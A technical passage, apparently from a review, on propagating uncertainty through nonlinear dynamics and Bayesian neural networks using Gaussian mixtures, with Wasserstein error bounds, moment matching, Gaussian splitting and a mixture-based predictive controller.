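| Cell | Contribution to q² | α | Contribution to the squared bound |
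|---|---|---|---|
| below −0.5 | 0.0079 | 0.16 | 0.0013 |
| −0.5 to 0 | 0.0068 | 0.16 | 0.0011 |
| 0 to 0.5 | 0.0068 | 0.64 | 0.0044 |
| above 0.5 | 0.0079 | 0.64 | 0.0051 |

The last column sums to 0.0118, whose square root is 0.108. Using the Lipschitz constant of 0.8 in every cell would give a bound of 0.8 × 0.171 = 0.137.

The coefficient α is the ρ-th power of a slope. Both 2025 papers in places set α equal to the Lipschitz constant itself, a slip in notation that does not affect the theorems. With ρ = 2, a Lipschitz constant of 0.25 requires α = 0.0625, and a program that used 0.25 instead would return a valid bound twice as large as necessary. A Lipschitz constant of 2 requires α = 4, and a program that used 2 could return a bound below the true distance.

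The actual distance between the mixture and the true distribution at step 1, computed numerically, is about 0.044. Before the noise is added, the distance is exactly 0.108, because f preserves the order of the states and an order-preserving transport plan is optimal in one dimension. The noise then blurs both distributions and brings them closer together, but the proof uses only the fact that noise cannot increase the distance, which accounts for all of the excess in the bound.

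The Wasserstein bound therefore stays the same when the noise changes. With a standard deviation of 0.01, the total variation bound is close to 1 and uninformative, while the Wasserstein bound is still 0.108 and nearly tight. With a standard deviation of 1, the noise would hide nearly all the difference between the mixture and the true distribution, but the Wasserstein bound would not shrink to reflect this. Because computing it does not involve dividing by the noise covariance, it also works for a plant model that adds noise to the speed but not the position, where the total variation method fails.

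### Why the second step is harder

At the second step, the starting distribution is no longer available. The first step guarantees only that the true distribution lies in an ambiguity ball, the set of all distributions within 0.108 of the four-component mixture. The algorithm can quantise the mixture, but it has to bound the error for every distribution in the ball.

The cell bound fails here because its plan sends each state to the location of its own cell, and such a plan may not exist for the true distribution. In the running example, the true probability of a state below −0.5 is 0.013, but the mixture gives that cell only 0.004. The cell's location can receive only 0.004, so at least 0.009 of the true probability must move to locations in other cells. Coefficients that hold only within a cell do not bound how far apart f maps a state and a location in different cells.

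Figueiredo and colleagues therefore require the inequality for every location and every x in the whole state space. If θ is the radius of the ball, P̂ its centre, D the quantised centre and α_max the largest slope coefficient, then every Q in the ball satisfies

W(f#Q, f#D) ≤ ( α_max (θ + q)^ρ + Σᵢ P̂(Rᵢ) βᵢ )^(1/ρ).

This is the ball bound. They derive it by duality, a technique from distributionally robust optimisation, but a short direct argument also works. Since Q is within θ of P̂, and P̂ is within q of D, some plan takes Q to D with transport cost at most θ + q. If we apply f to both ends of every move in that plan, the transport cost of a move from x to cᵢ becomes at most αᵢ‖x − cᵢ‖^ρ + βᵢ. Replacing each αᵢ by α_max and averaging over the plan gives the formula.

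The bound averages the offsets but uses only the largest slope coefficient. The algorithm computes P̂(Rᵢ), the probability that ends up at each location, so it can average the offsets. It has no information about which moves are long, so the bound has to cover the worst case, in which all the movement is to the location with the largest slope coefficient.

This makes offsets more valuable. Figueiredo and colleagues illustrate the choice with the sigmoid function, 1/(1 + e^(−x)), and a location at 5. The steepest slope of the sigmoid is 0.25, at zero, but measured from 5 no chord is steeper than 0.13. So with ρ = 2 one can take α = 0.13² and no offset. One can also take α = 0.09² with an offset of 0.4, or even α = 0 with an offset just below 1, since the sigmoid never changes by more than 1. A large offset costs little at a location with little probability, and removing that location's slope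 can reduce α_max for everyone else. The algorithm tries this on the steepest locations in turn and stops when the bound no longer improves. (How to compute valid coefficients for a large network is a separate problem.)

For a bounded f, offsets also stop the bound from growing without limit. In Figueiredo and colleagues' tests on a network layer and on Mountain Car, the bound levelled off as they enlarged the starting ball, because the algorithm chose α = 0 at most locations. For the Dubins car, which is not stable, the ball kept expanding.

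The ReLU network does not benefit in this way. Its output is unbounded, and the chord from any negative location to a state far enough to the right has a slope of almost 0.8. So α is 0.64 at all four locations, including those where f has slope 0.4 nearby. If the second step keeps the same cuts and uses the mixture's mean in each cell as that cell's location, q is 0.113, and the bound becomes 0.8 × (0.108 + 0.113) = 0.177.

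### A ball of radius zero

The ball bound does not reduce to the cell bound as θ shrinks to zero, even though a ball of radius zero contains only its centre. At the first step of the running example, where the starting distribution is known and θ is zero, the ball bound is 0.137 and the cell bound is 0.108.

Figueiredo and colleagues explain the gap with a small example in the plane. All the probability is at the origin, the only location is 0.1 directly above it, and f doubles horizontal distances and divides vertical ones by ten. The move from the origin to the location is vertical, so f shortens it to 0.01, and the cell bound can be as small as 0.01. The ball bound is 0.2, twenty times as large, because it uses only the length of the move and not its direction, and so must allow for a horizontal move. In general, the quantisation error q comes from a plan that is fully known, but the ball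 bound treats q like the inherited error θ, whose plan is unknown.

The triangle inequality can separate the two. The distance from f#Q to f#D is at most the distance from f#Q to f#P̂ plus the distance from f#P̂ to f#D. The first distance is at most Lθ, where L is the Lipschitz constant, and the cell bound covers the second, since P̂ is known. At the second step of the running example this gives 0.8 × 0.108 + 0.072 = 0.158, which is tighter than 0.177, and it reduces to the cell bound when θ is zero. Figueiredo and colleagues use the same inequality to prove that finer cells eventually remove the quantisation error, though not to compute their radii. The ball bound can still be smaller for a bounded network with one very steep region. Such a network has a large L, and Lθ keeps growing with θ, whereas the ball bound can use offsets to cap the error. Both bounds are valid, so a program could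 compute both at each step and keep the smaller.

### Keeping the mixture, and noise that is itself uncertain

The method of Figueiredo and colleagues covers a more general system, x(k+1) = f(x(k), w(k)), where the noise can enter in any way. For example, a sensor can get noisier at high speed. However, the method quantises the state and the noise together, and its approximation at every step is a set of weighted points. If a grid has 100 locations for the state and 100 for the noise, the next step starts with 10,000 combinations. Adams and colleagues say the earlier method scales badly because of this product.

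Additive noise does not need quantising. Adams and colleagues quantise only the state, so the centre of each ball is the Gaussian mixture of the basic scheme, and known noise adds no error. In the running example, quantising the noise with the same four-cell pattern would add 0.034 to the bound at every step.

Their version also drops the assumption that anyone knows the initial distribution and the noise exactly. Engineers usually estimate both from data. Adams and colleagues assume only that the true initial distribution lies within θ(0) of a given Gaussian mixture, and the true noise distribution within θ_w of another. There are statistical methods that produce such radii from samples. The radius then follows the rule

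θ(k+1) = θ_w + ( α_max (θ(k) + q(k))^ρ + Σᵢ P̂(k)(Rᵢ) βᵢ )^(1/ρ).

The proof first replaces the state distribution while keeping the noise fixed, which introduces an error of at most the ball bound. It then replaces the noise while keeping the state distribution fixed, which introduces an error of at most θ_w. By induction, the ball at each step contains every distribution that the system could have at that step. The ball is simpler than the exact set of these distributions, which has a complicated shape because f is nonlinear.

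Uncertainty about the start enters this rule once, and a contracting system gradually forgets it. Uncertainty about the noise comes back at every step.

The radius therefore combines two kinds of error, which Prattis and colleagues distinguish in their work on predictive control. In most robust control with Wasserstein balls, the radius represents ignorance about the disturbance, which only more data can reduce. Prattis and colleagues assume a known noise distribution, so their radius represents approximation error, which more components reduce. They hold the weights and grids fixed while the optimiser runs, accepting a larger radius in return for speed. The rule of Adams and colleagues combines both kinds of error in θ(k), so an engineer who finds a large θ(k) has to check θ(0), θ_w and q to decide whether to collect data or add components.

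To limit the size of the mixture, Adams and colleagues can also merge nearby points after applying f, before they add the noise. They compute the Wasserstein distance between the weighted points before and after merging by solving a linear programme. Since the merging happens after f, the triangle inequality puts its error outside the bracket, next to θ_w. Their algorithm as printed instead adds the error to θ(k), inside the bracket. This undercounts the merging error when f is contracting, so anyone implementing the method should add it outside.

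### Averages and costs

A Wasserstein radius gives direct limits on averages. For ρ = 2, Adams and colleagues' 2024 paper shows that the two distributions' root mean square distances from the origin differ by at most the radius. Shifting the coordinates extends this to the distance from any target point.

In the running example, the mixture's root mean square distance from zero at step 1 is 0.313. The bound of 0.108 guarantees that the true value is between 0.205 and 0.422, and it is 0.332. If the control cost is x², the expected cost must be between 0.042 and 0.178. The mixture gives 0.098, and the correct figure is 0.110.

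Prattis and colleagues use the same idea for a planning horizon of several steps with quadratic costs, the commonest kind in control. They prove that the error in the expected cost is at most a sum over the steps, where each term is the radius times the size of the cost matrix times

r = √( 2 (mean squared distance from the target under the mixture + the same under the true distribution) ).

The formula cannot be computed directly because r depends on the true distribution, but the root mean square limit above gives an upper bound on r. The mixture's own expected cost has a closed form: the weighted average of the costs at the component means, plus a constant that depends only on the noise and the cost matrix. The optimiser can ignore the constant and evaluate the cost only at the component means.

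Getting a limit on the probability of an event from a radius takes a further argument and loses accuracy.

### What the experiments show about shape

Adams and colleagues ran their method for 20 steps on systems whose distributions split. One system is a plane with obstacles and two target regions, where a controller switches between five linear rules to steer the state to a target. From each of two starting places, the cloud of states divides in two at the third step and later comes back together, and samples from the mixture show the same division. A single Gaussian would have covered the gap between the two parts. In the Mountain Car experiment of Figueiredo and colleagues, 100 weighted points likewise reproduce the two peaks at the tenth step.

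This comparison with simulations is good evidence that the approximations get the shape right, but the proved radii are too large to establish it. The Mountain Car map keeps each coordinate of its output in a range about 1.7 wide, so no two outputs can be more than about 2.4 apart. The proved bound at the tenth step is 3.0, which is weaker than what the range alone guarantees, even after allowing for noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 in each coordinate.

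In the rotating system that ends in two clumps, which Adams and colleagues call Double Spiral, the map multiplies the distance from the origin by 0.8, wherever the state is, and the noise has a standard deviation of 0.01 in each coordinate. If the noise has exactly that distribution, the root mean square distance from the origin after 20 steps can be calculated without approximation and is 0.024. The smallest radius that Adams and colleagues report for that step is 0.054. A distribution with all its probability at the origin would therefore be closer to the true distribution than the mixture is guaranteed to be. The proof shows that the state ends up near the origin, but does not establish how many clumps there are.

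Suppose the mixture consists of two equal, very narrow clumps a distance d apart. The closest Gaussian in Wasserstein distance with ρ = 2 is 0.30d away. If the proved radius is smaller than that, the true distribution cannot be Gaussian, and a controller that plans with a single Gaussian is using the wrong shape.

Adams and colleagues also draw a circle at each step, centred on the mixture's mean and with the proved radius, which must contain the true mean. For the obstacle benchmark, which has no neural network, the circles prove that the mean does not enter an obstacle before it reaches a target. This guarantee is limited because when the distribution splits, its mean can lie in the empty space between the parts. At the third step, the circle could be clear of every obstacle while one of the two parts is inside one. For the pendulum network, the circles grow slowly over the 20 steps, which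 Adams and colleagues attribute to the difficulty of finding tight slope coefficients for a network. The circles are still small enough to show roughly how close the average state has come to the pendulum's resting position.

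## Networks whose weights are random

The methods above treat the network's weights as known. But many different networks would fit a few hundred measurements of a robot about equally well, and their predictions can differ away from the data. A Bayesian neural network represents this uncertainty as a probability distribution over the weights. The distribution usually comes from approximating Bayes' rule, for example by variational inference, which looks for the best-fitting distribution of a simple kind, often a Gaussian. *Uncertainty propagation in auto-regressive random neural network models* (2026) uses a cruder method, estimating the distribution from a network's weights at different points in its training.

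With random weights, even a known input gives a random output. Adams and colleagues approximate this output's distribution by a Gaussian mixture in their 2024 paper on finite networks, published in the *Journal of Machine Learning Research* in January 2026. They treat layers much as the other methods treat time steps, with one layer's output as the state and the next layer's random weights as the noise. This layer-by-layer description comes from *BNN-DP* (2023), an earlier paper by the same four researchers about robustness to small, malicious changes in the input.

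### A random weight times a random input

For example, a layer with one neuron and no activation function has output wz, where the weight w and the input z are independent Gaussians with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. For a fixed z, the output is Gaussian with mean 0 and standard deviation |z|, so averaging over z mixes Gaussians that share a centre but have very different widths. The result has variance 1, like a standard Gaussian, but its density is infinite at zero and its tails are heavier. The output lies more than 3 away from zero with probability 0.020, about seven times the Gaussian figure of 0.0027.

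Quantising z approximates the output distribution well. Cutting the range of z at −1, 0 and 1 gives four cells, with means −1.53, −0.46, 0.46 and 1.53. If z is fixed at one of these means, the output is Gaussian with mean zero and standard deviation equal to that mean's absolute value. Means of opposite sign give the same Gaussian, so the approximation is a mixture of two Gaussians, one with weight 0.683 and standard deviation 0.46, the other with weight 0.317 and standard deviation 1.53. Under this mixture, the probability of landing more than 3 from zero is 0.016, which is below the correct value but fairly close to it.

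### One full layer

In a real layer, z is a vector, the weights form a matrix W, and there is a vector b of biases. Adams and colleagues assume that W and b are Gaussian and that the weights of different layers are independent. They quantise the distribution of z and apply the activation function σ to each location c, which gives a fixed vector v = σ(c). The layer's output Wv + b is then a weighted sum of jointly Gaussian numbers, so it is Gaussian. If W and b are independent of each other, it has

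- mean M v + m,
- covariance S + Σⱼ Σₗ vⱼ vₗ Cⱼₗ.

Here M and m are the means of W and b, S is the covariance of b, and Cⱼₗ is the covariance between columns j and l of W. The sums run over the columns of W, one for each incoming neuron. The published formula mistakenly sums over the outgoing neurons. As in the basic scheme, the Gaussians from all the locations form the mixture that enters the next layer. The first layer's input is known, so it needs no quantisation and its output is exactly Gaussian.

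The covariance here depends on v, unlike in the additive-noise scheme, and a location with large activations produces a wide component. A single grid of boxes therefore no longer suits the whole mixture, so Adams and colleagues quantise each component on its own grid. With ten locations per component, one Gaussian becomes ten after one layer and a hundred after two. To stop this growth, they group components with nearby means before each quantisation and replace each group with a single Gaussian that has the group's mean and covariance.

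### The bound across layers

Let E(k) be the bound on the Wasserstein distance of order 2 between the true and approximate distributions at layer k. It starts at zero and follows the rule

E(k+1) = L(k) · [ E(k) + c(k) + q(k) ].

As before, q(k) is the quantisation error, and c(k) is the error from merging components. Adams and colleagues bound c(k) by considering only transport plans that move whole components onto whole components, which reduces the problem to a linear programme. L(k) is the Lipschitz constant of the activation function times the root mean square of ‖W‖, where ‖W‖ is the largest factor by which the random matrix W stretches a vector.

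The proof applies the same random weights to a true and an approximate input to the layer. If the inputs differ by d after the activation, the outputs differ by Wd, whose length is at most ‖W‖ times the length of d. Averaging over the weights gives the rule.

The root mean square of ‖W‖ has no simple formula, so the paper replaces it with an upper limit, ‖M‖ plus the square root of the sum of all the weights' variances. This limit is very loose for wide layers. For a layer with 128 inputs and 128 outputs, whose independent weights have mean zero and standard deviation 0.1, it is 12.8. The proof doesn't need ‖W‖, because d is independent of W. The mean square length of Wd is then dᵀE[WᵀW]d, which is at most the largest eigenvalue of E[WᵀW] times the squared length of d. The square root of that eigenvalue can replace the root mean square of ‖W‖, and it can be computed directly from the means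 and covariances of the weights. In this example it is 1.13, so over two such layers the errors would grow by a factor of 1.28 instead of 164.

Unrolling the rule shows that an error made at layer k is multiplied by L(k) and every later factor before it reaches the output, so a target for the final error determines how accurate each layer has to be. One example in the paper has two hidden layers with one neuron each, factors of 0.5 and 0.41, and a target of 0.2. Splitting the target equally between the layers allows an error of 0.1 / (0.5 × 0.41) = 0.49 in the first and 0.1 / 0.41 = 0.24 in the second. Merging five components into three uses 0.02 of the second layer's allowance. Five well-placed locations in the first hidden layer and ten in the second then give a total bound of about 0.15.

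Adams and colleagues prove that, for any positive target, enough locations and mild enough merging bring the bound below it. A layer with many neurons that vary a lot can require an enormous number of locations.

### A finite set of inputs

The theorem also covers several inputs at once. One stacks a copy of the network for each input, gives all the copies the same random weights, and approximates the joint distribution of their outputs with a mixture. The mixture reflects the correlations between outputs. For example, if the network's output at one input is higher than expected, its output at a nearby input probably is too.

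The guarantee holds only for a finite set of inputs chosen in advance. It does not bound the error at inputs between them. Adams and colleagues say that some applications need approximations valid over a whole region of inputs, and leave this to future work.

### How large the errors are

The experiments cover networks for regression and image classification. Each number below is an average over 100 test inputs, and "1 × 128" means one hidden layer of 128 neurons. The relative error is the Wasserstein distance divided by the root mean square size of the mixture's output. The errors are estimated from 1,000 samples of each distribution.

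| Data | Random part of the network | Estimated error | Proved bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noisy sine waves | 1 × 64, variational | 0.001 | 0.33 |
| Noisy sine waves | 2 × 64, variational | 0.004 | 1.64 |
| Robot arm (Kin8nm) | 1 × 128, variational | 0.0001 | 0.04 |
| Robot arm (Kin8nm) | 2 × 128, variational | 0.0002 | 0.46 |
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 1 × 128, variational | 0.0006 | 0.05 |
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 2 × 128, variational | 0.001 | 0.45 |
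| Photographs (CIFAR-10) | 2 × 128, variational | 0.049 | 2.36 |
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 1 × 64, dropout | 0.28 | 0.94 |
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 2 × 64, dropout | 0.42 | 1.38 |

A point at zero has a relative distance of 1 from the mixture, so a bound above 1 does not rule out that the network always outputs zero. By this standard, the bounds are informative for all the variational networks with one random hidden layer, but for only some of those with two. The largest bound, 180, is for a network that combines dropout in its convolutional layers with a variational layer of 32 neurons.

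The estimated errors are much smaller, but they can make the approximation look better than it is, because the divisor includes the mean of the output as well as its spread. If a network outputs 10 give or take 0.1, even approximating the output by a single point at 10 gives a relative error of only 0.01, so a small relative error doesn't show that the mixture has the right shape.

It is also unclear how many locations these bounds require. The paper reports them with ten locations per component and merging to five components, but elsewhere lists several identical bounds with 100 locations and three components. The difference matters because in the same experiments the bound falls roughly in inverse proportion to the number of locations.

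Merging mixture components usually loosens the bound more for dropout networks than for variational ones. For most variational networks, reducing each hidden layer's mixture to one Gaussian hardly changes the bound, which is 0.450 for the larger digit network, against 0.449 with no merging. Dropout switches neurons off at random, so a layer of n neurons has 2ⁿ possible patterns and its output distribution can have many peaks. Keeping 10,000 components instead of ten reduces the bound for the smaller dropout network from 0.94 to 0.36.

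### Choosing a prior

Bayesian training starts from a prior, a distribution over the weights before any data arrive. The usual prior draws every weight independently from the same Gaussian, but deep networks drawn from it tend to be nearly flat functions. An engineer who expects a smooth, oscillating function can describe it more easily with a Gaussian process, a distribution over functions whose values at any finite set of inputs are jointly Gaussian. The engineer must then find weight variances that make the network behave like that process.

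Adams and colleagues tune the means and variances of a network's weights to bring the network closer to a Gaussian process. By the triangle inequality, the distance from the network to the process is at most their bound on the distance from the network to the mixture, plus the distance from the mixture to the process. The bound is differentiable almost everywhere in the means and variances, so they minimise a weighted sum of these two terms by gradient descent. For a network with two hidden layers of 64 neurons and a process with a length scale of 1, the estimated relative distance at 20 test inputs falls from 0.97 to 0.25, compared with 0.30 for a competing method based on the Wasserstein distance of order 1. The resulting prior over the weights also gives better predictions after training on several standard regression problems.

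This is good evidence that the mixture is useful, but weaker evidence for the bound, which has a weight of only 0.01 in the sum.

### One draw or a fresh draw at every step

In a dynamics model the network's output becomes its next input, so we have to decide whether to keep the same weights at every step or draw new ones. If the random weights represent uncertainty about a fixed system, we should draw them once and use them for the whole trajectory. Drawing new weights at every step suits a controller that does the same each time it acts. Wicker, Laurenti and colleagues (2023), in *Probabilistic Reach-Avoid for Bayesian Neural Networks*, also draw new weights at every step for learned dynamics, and describe this as common in the literature. This choice is convenient because the next state then depends on the past only through the current state.

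The two models give the same distribution after the first step but can give very different ones after that. Suppose that x(k+1) = g x(k), where g is Gaussian with mean 0.9 and standard deviation 0.2. If g is drawn afresh at every step, the mean square of the state shrinks by 15% per step and the state converges to zero. If g is drawn once and reused, there is a 31% chance that it is above 1, in which case the state grows without bound.

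Hewing, Arcari and colleagues (2019), in *On Simulation and Trajectory Prediction with Gaussian Process Dynamics*, study the same choice for Gaussian processes and warn that assuming independence between steps can seriously understate the uncertainty. One of their examples is x(k+1) = 0.95 x(k) + θ + noise, with an unknown offset θ. After ten steps from a known start, a constant offset contributes a standard deviation 8.0 times that of θ, while offsets drawn independently at each step contribute only 2.6 times, because they partly cancel. Independent draws can also overstate the uncertainty. If 0.95 becomes −0.95, the effects of a constant offset largely cancel, and in the long run it contributes 0.51 times the standard deviation of θ, against 3.2 times for independent draws.

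If the weights are drawn afresh at each step, the layer-by-layer bound extends to several steps, because ten steps of a network amount to one network ten times as deep with independent weights in every layer. The noise added between steps cannot increase the distance. However, the factors L(k) multiply over every layer of every step, and the published bounds are already loose at two hidden layers. The method of Figueiredo and colleagues also allows fresh weights in principle, since it handles noise that enters f in any way, but it would have to quantise thousands of weights along with the state.

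If the weights are drawn once and reused at every step, the proof fails at the second step, because it requires the weights to be independent of the layer's input, and that input now depends on the same weights. The result for finite sets of inputs does use one draw for all inputs, but it requires the inputs to be given in advance. On a trajectory they are not, since the second input is the first output plus noise.

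For Gaussian processes, Hewing and colleagues simulate trajectories correctly by making each new function value depend on all earlier ones. The computation this requires grows with the cube of the number of steps. *Gaussian processes for dynamics learning in model predictive control* (2025), a review, notes that such sampling becomes especially difficult over long horizons.

In *Infinite Time Horizon Safety of Bayesian Neural Networks*, Lechner, Žikelić and colleagues (2021) prove that a system whose controller has random weights stays safe as long as every sampled weight lies within a certain interval around its mean. They make the controller reject samples outside these intervals. The proof covers any sequence of weights within the intervals, so it holds whether the weights are drawn once or redrawn as the system runs. It does not give the distribution of the state.

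A single draw of the weights is manageable when only finitely many networks are possible. Engineers often train an ensemble, a handful of networks on the same data, and *HopCast* (2025) describes a simulation method in which each trajectory stays with one member throughout. If the members are equally likely, one can compute a mixture and an error bound for each member, then average the mixtures. The total variation error of the result is at most the average of the members' total variation errors, and its squared Wasserstein error of order 2 is at most the average of the members' squared Wasserstein errors. For a Gaussian distribution over weights, one would first have to replace the distribution with finitely many networks and bound the effect of that replacement on the whole trajectory. The theorem of Adams and colleagues does not give this bound.

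## The case for mixtures without a computed error bound

Most engineers who predict with Gaussians or Gaussian mixtures never compute an error bound. Their code runs inside a larger system, such as a radar tracker or a robot's controller, which needs each prediction within milliseconds. They compare the predictions with simulations, and if the two agree closely enough, they use the method.

Using mixtures without a computed error bound can be reasonable. Much of the work is filtering, which means estimating a state from noisy measurements as they arrive. The standard tool, the Kalman filter, predicts the next state as a Gaussian, corrects the prediction with a new measurement, and repeats. A moderate prediction error often does little harm because the next measurement corrects it, whereas a bound over ten steps has to cover errors that build up without correction. Engineers also can't generally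 compute the exact answer instead. Kuang and Lin (2026), in *Exact Gaussian Moment Matching for Residual Networks*, note that finding a network's exact output distribution is NP-hard, so no known algorithm does it efficiently for large networks in general.

### Three ways to push a Gaussian through f

Suppose the state is Gaussian with mean m and covariance V, and we want a Gaussian for the next state.

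Linearisation, the method used in the extended Kalman filter, replaces f with its tangent at m. If A is the matrix of slopes at m, the new mean is f(m) and the new covariance is AVAᵀ + Σ, as for a linear system.

The sigma-point method, used in the unscented Kalman filter, needs no derivatives. It picks a few weighted points with mean m and covariance V, runs f on each, and takes the weighted mean and covariance of the results. In one dimension, a common choice is m with weight 2/3 and the points √3 standard deviations above and below m with weight 1/6 each.

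Strict moment matching uses the exact mean and covariance of f(x). Formulas exist for a single layer of many networks. For example, if z is Gaussian with mean μ and variance ν, the mean of sin(z) is e^(−ν/2) sin μ. Kuang and Lin derive such formulas, including the covariances between neurons, for ReLU and four other activation functions. In a deep network, they apply the formulas layer by layer, treating each layer's output as Gaussian. The mean and covariance are exact with one hidden layer and approximate with more.

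The two-neuron ReLU network is awkward for linearisation because the starting mean lies exactly on the kink. At step 1, linearisation gives a mean of 0 instead of 0.080, and a variance of 0.17 or 0.05 instead of 0.104, depending on which slope the software uses. The three sigma points give a mean of 0.058 and a variance of 0.107, while moment matching gets both right.

However, a Gaussian with the correct moments does not always give the best probabilities. *Uncertainty Quantification via Stable Distribution Propagation* (Petersen, Mishra and colleagues, 2024) shows that local linearisation is an optimal approximation in total variation for the ReLU function. The running example suggests why. With the steeper slope, the linearised Gaussian reproduces the right-hand tail almost perfectly and gives the correct probability of 0.0076 that the state exceeds 1. The Gaussian with the correct mean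 and variance gives 0.0021.

Kuang and Lin use tiny networks to show that all three methods can also fail completely. If the network computes sin(x) and x has mean 0 and standard deviation 3, linearisation predicts a variance of 9, although the true variance is about 0.5. If the sigma points all land where a sine wave crosses zero, the predicted variance is zero. Their example for layer-by-layer moment matching has a hidden neuron that outputs 0 or 2 with equal probability, followed by one that switches on only when its input is above 3. The second neuron never switches on, but the matched Gaussian has mean 1 and standard deviation 1, so it puts 2.3% of its probability above 3. Increasing the output weight can make the resulting error arbitrarily large.

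Such failures require a wide input or a sharp nonlinearity. Kuang and Lin prove that, for narrow inputs and smooth activation functions, halving the input's spread cuts the error of moment matching by a factor of about 16, compared with 4 for linearisation. They measure this error by the averages of smooth functions. Their result gives the rate at which the error shrinks, but not its size for a given network.

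The practical gains can be large. Kuang and Lin (2025), in *Assumed Density Filtering and Smoothing with Neural Network Surrogate Models*, filtered the Lorenz system, a chaotic model of atmospheric convection, using a neural network as a surrogate for its dynamics. Their measurements were one time unit apart, whereas earlier studies used steps of 0.01 or less. The root mean square error was 9.8 with moment matching, 12.5 with the best sigma-point filter and 71 with linearisation. The linearised filter did worse than reporting the same state every time.

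### Splitting a component that is too wide

A single Gaussian cannot represent a distribution with two peaks, however accurate its moments. But all three methods also work on a mixture, one component at a time, and they work better on narrow components because a smooth f is nearly linear over a short distance. Gaussian splitting therefore finds components too wide for f to be nearly linear across them, replaces each with several narrower ones that add up to almost the same shape, and pushes those through f separately.

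A standard Gaussian, for instance, is close to a mixture of three Gaussians with means −1, 0 and 1, weights 1/4, 1/2 and 1/4, and a shared standard deviation of 0.707. The two distributions have the same mean and variance, and the total variation distance between them is 0.018, compared with 1 between the Gaussian and any quantisation of it.

Applying this split to the starting distribution of the running example, and moment matching to each component, gives the third row below.

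| Distribution at step 1 | Mean | Variance | Probability of 0.3 to 0.5 | Probability above 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | 0.080 | 0.104 | 0.121 | 0.0076 |
| One matched Gaussian | 0.080 | 0.104 | 0.151 | 0.0021 |
| Three components, by splitting | 0.081 | 0.103 | 0.129 | 0.0051 |
| Four components, by cutting cells | 0.080 | 0.092 | 0.063 | 0.00001 |

Three components produced by splitting do far better than four produced from cells. Splitting keeps the spread that quantisation discards and propagates it through an approximation of f. Finer cells would eliminate the difference, but splitting is clearly better when there are only a few components.

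Splitting also works without noise, whereas cutting the state space into cells would then leave only points, not Gaussians. Its error can also fall faster as the components get narrower. In one dimension, if the second derivative of f is at most C in absolute value, linearising a component of standard deviation s causes a Wasserstein error (with ρ = 2) of at most 0.87Cs². Halving s divides this bound by four, while halving the width of the cells only halves the quantisation error. The bound follows from pairing each state's image under f with its image under the tangent.

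So splitting does not rule out a formal bound, but the bound would need a guaranteed limit on the curvature, which ReLU networks lack at their kinks, and would have to include the error of the split itself. *Input uncertainty propagation through trained neural networks* (Monchot, Coquelin and colleagues, 2023) makes partial progress towards such a bound by using a Wasserstein criterion to control the splitting and proving that the estimated output distribution converges.

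Each three-way split adds two components, so over many steps the algorithm also has to merge components. Splitting also makes the tails less accurate. The three-component mixture above puts 0.0012 of its probability more than three standard deviations from the mean, less than half the correct 0.0027. Mikhin and Xiourouppa (2026), in *A flexible and robust approach to univariate Gaussian splitting*, consider the tails less important in tracking because the target will not be infinitely far away. But when the probability of a collision must be below 1%, the tail may be the only part that matters.

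### Choosing how, where and when to split

Engineers usually work out one-dimensional splits in advance and store them. Kulik and LeGrand (2024), in *Nonlinearity and Uncertainty Informed Moment-Matching Gaussian Mixture Splitting*, minimise the squared difference between the original density and the mixture, plus a penalty on wide components, while keeping the variance fixed. Without the penalty, the best approximation to a Gaussian would be the Gaussian itself. Mikhin and Xiourouppa reviewed the published splits and found that nearly all of them narrow the components only modestly. In one widely used set, the components are 0.67 times as wide as the original when there are three of them and 0.44 times as wide when there are five. Mikhin and Xiourouppa propose choosing the width and number of components first, since these determine the accuracy and the amount of computation, and then solving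 for the weights and spacing.

In several dimensions, the algorithm places the new means along a line through the old mean and narrows the covariance in that direction, so that the overall mean and covariance stay the same. The spacing must depend on how much the state varies along that line when everything perpendicular to it is held fixed. If two coordinates are strongly correlated, this variation can be much smaller than the ordinary spread along the line, and basing the spacing on the ordinary spread could produce a component with negative variance.

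The choice of line matters a great deal. The simplest rule is to split along the direction of greatest uncertainty, but *Two-Filter Adaptive Gaussian Mixture Smoothing for Nonlinear Systems* (2026) notes that this rule ignores f. Another rule picks the direction that f stretches most. In *Higher-Order Tensor-Based Deferral of Gaussian Splitting for Orbit Uncertainty Propagation*, Siciliano, LeGrand and Kulik (2025) compared these and other rules on three orbits, always ending with 27 components and treating 10,000 simulated trajectories as the truth. The table gives the error in the predicted mean, in standard deviations.

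| Direction of the split | Geostationary orbit | Highly elliptical orbit | Earth–Moon orbit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greatest uncertainty | 2.42 | 4.71 | 0.24 |
| Greatest stretching | 0.14 | 2.75 | 7.76 |
| Greatest stretching, scaled by uncertainty | 0.11 | 0.11 | 0.19 |

The combined rule did well on all three orbits. Splitting gains nothing in a direction where f bends sharply but the state hardly varies.

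Siciliano and colleagues also choose when to split. Splitting everything at the start would mean computing 27 trajectories for the whole period, which is 21 days for the Earth–Moon orbit. Instead, they follow one component and measure how much the slopes of the orbital map change within one standard deviation of its centre, relative to the spread of the output. They multiply this by the component's weight, which allows unlikely components more nonlinearity before they are split. The algorithm splits the component in three at the last moment when the product is still below 0.25, then treats each part in the same way. It uses the last such moment because the nonlinearity can rise and then fall again, which would make an early split unnecessary.

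On the Earth–Moon orbit, three versions of this algorithm took 16%, 56% and 72% as long as splitting at the start. The two slower versions were as accurate as splitting at the start, to within the sampling error of the simulations, while the fastest was somewhat worse. Even with every split at the start, the variance was off by a factor of 1.6 in the worst direction. A more accurate formula for moving each component reduced this factor to 1.4 and the error in the mean from 0.21 to 0.04 standard deviations. But with that formula, the only deferred version that matched the accuracy of splitting at the start took 97% as long.

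### A controller with three locations

The predictive controller of Prattis and colleagues uses cells and takes its propagation scheme, which includes Wasserstein bounds, from Adams and colleagues. In practice, the controller is more like the methods above.

At each step, the controller looks for the peaks of the predicted mixture, fits a Gaussian to each peak and places a small grid of locations on that Gaussian. To estimate the probability of breaking a constraint, it linearises the constraint around each component and adds up the Gaussian probabilities. This gives one constraint per future step, however many components there are. The scenario approach, a common alternative, plans against a set of sampled disturbances and needs separate constraints for each.

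The table covers the robot and obstacle tasks described earlier, with 20 disturbance sequences for each task. It also adds results for noise with a single peak. The double vortex is the task with two elliptical obstacles, and its dynamics change at a vertical line. Costs are averages over the runs without violations, and each violation figure averages the worst violation in each run.

| Task and noise | Controller | Cost | Violation | Time per plan (ms) |
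|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vortex, one hump | Single Gaussian | 46.6 | 0 | 3.8 |
| | 20 scenarios | 29.8 | 0.12 | 156 |
| | Mixture | 29.6 | 0 | 99.7 |
| Vortex, two humps | Single Gaussian | 48.1 | 0.29 | 6.9 |
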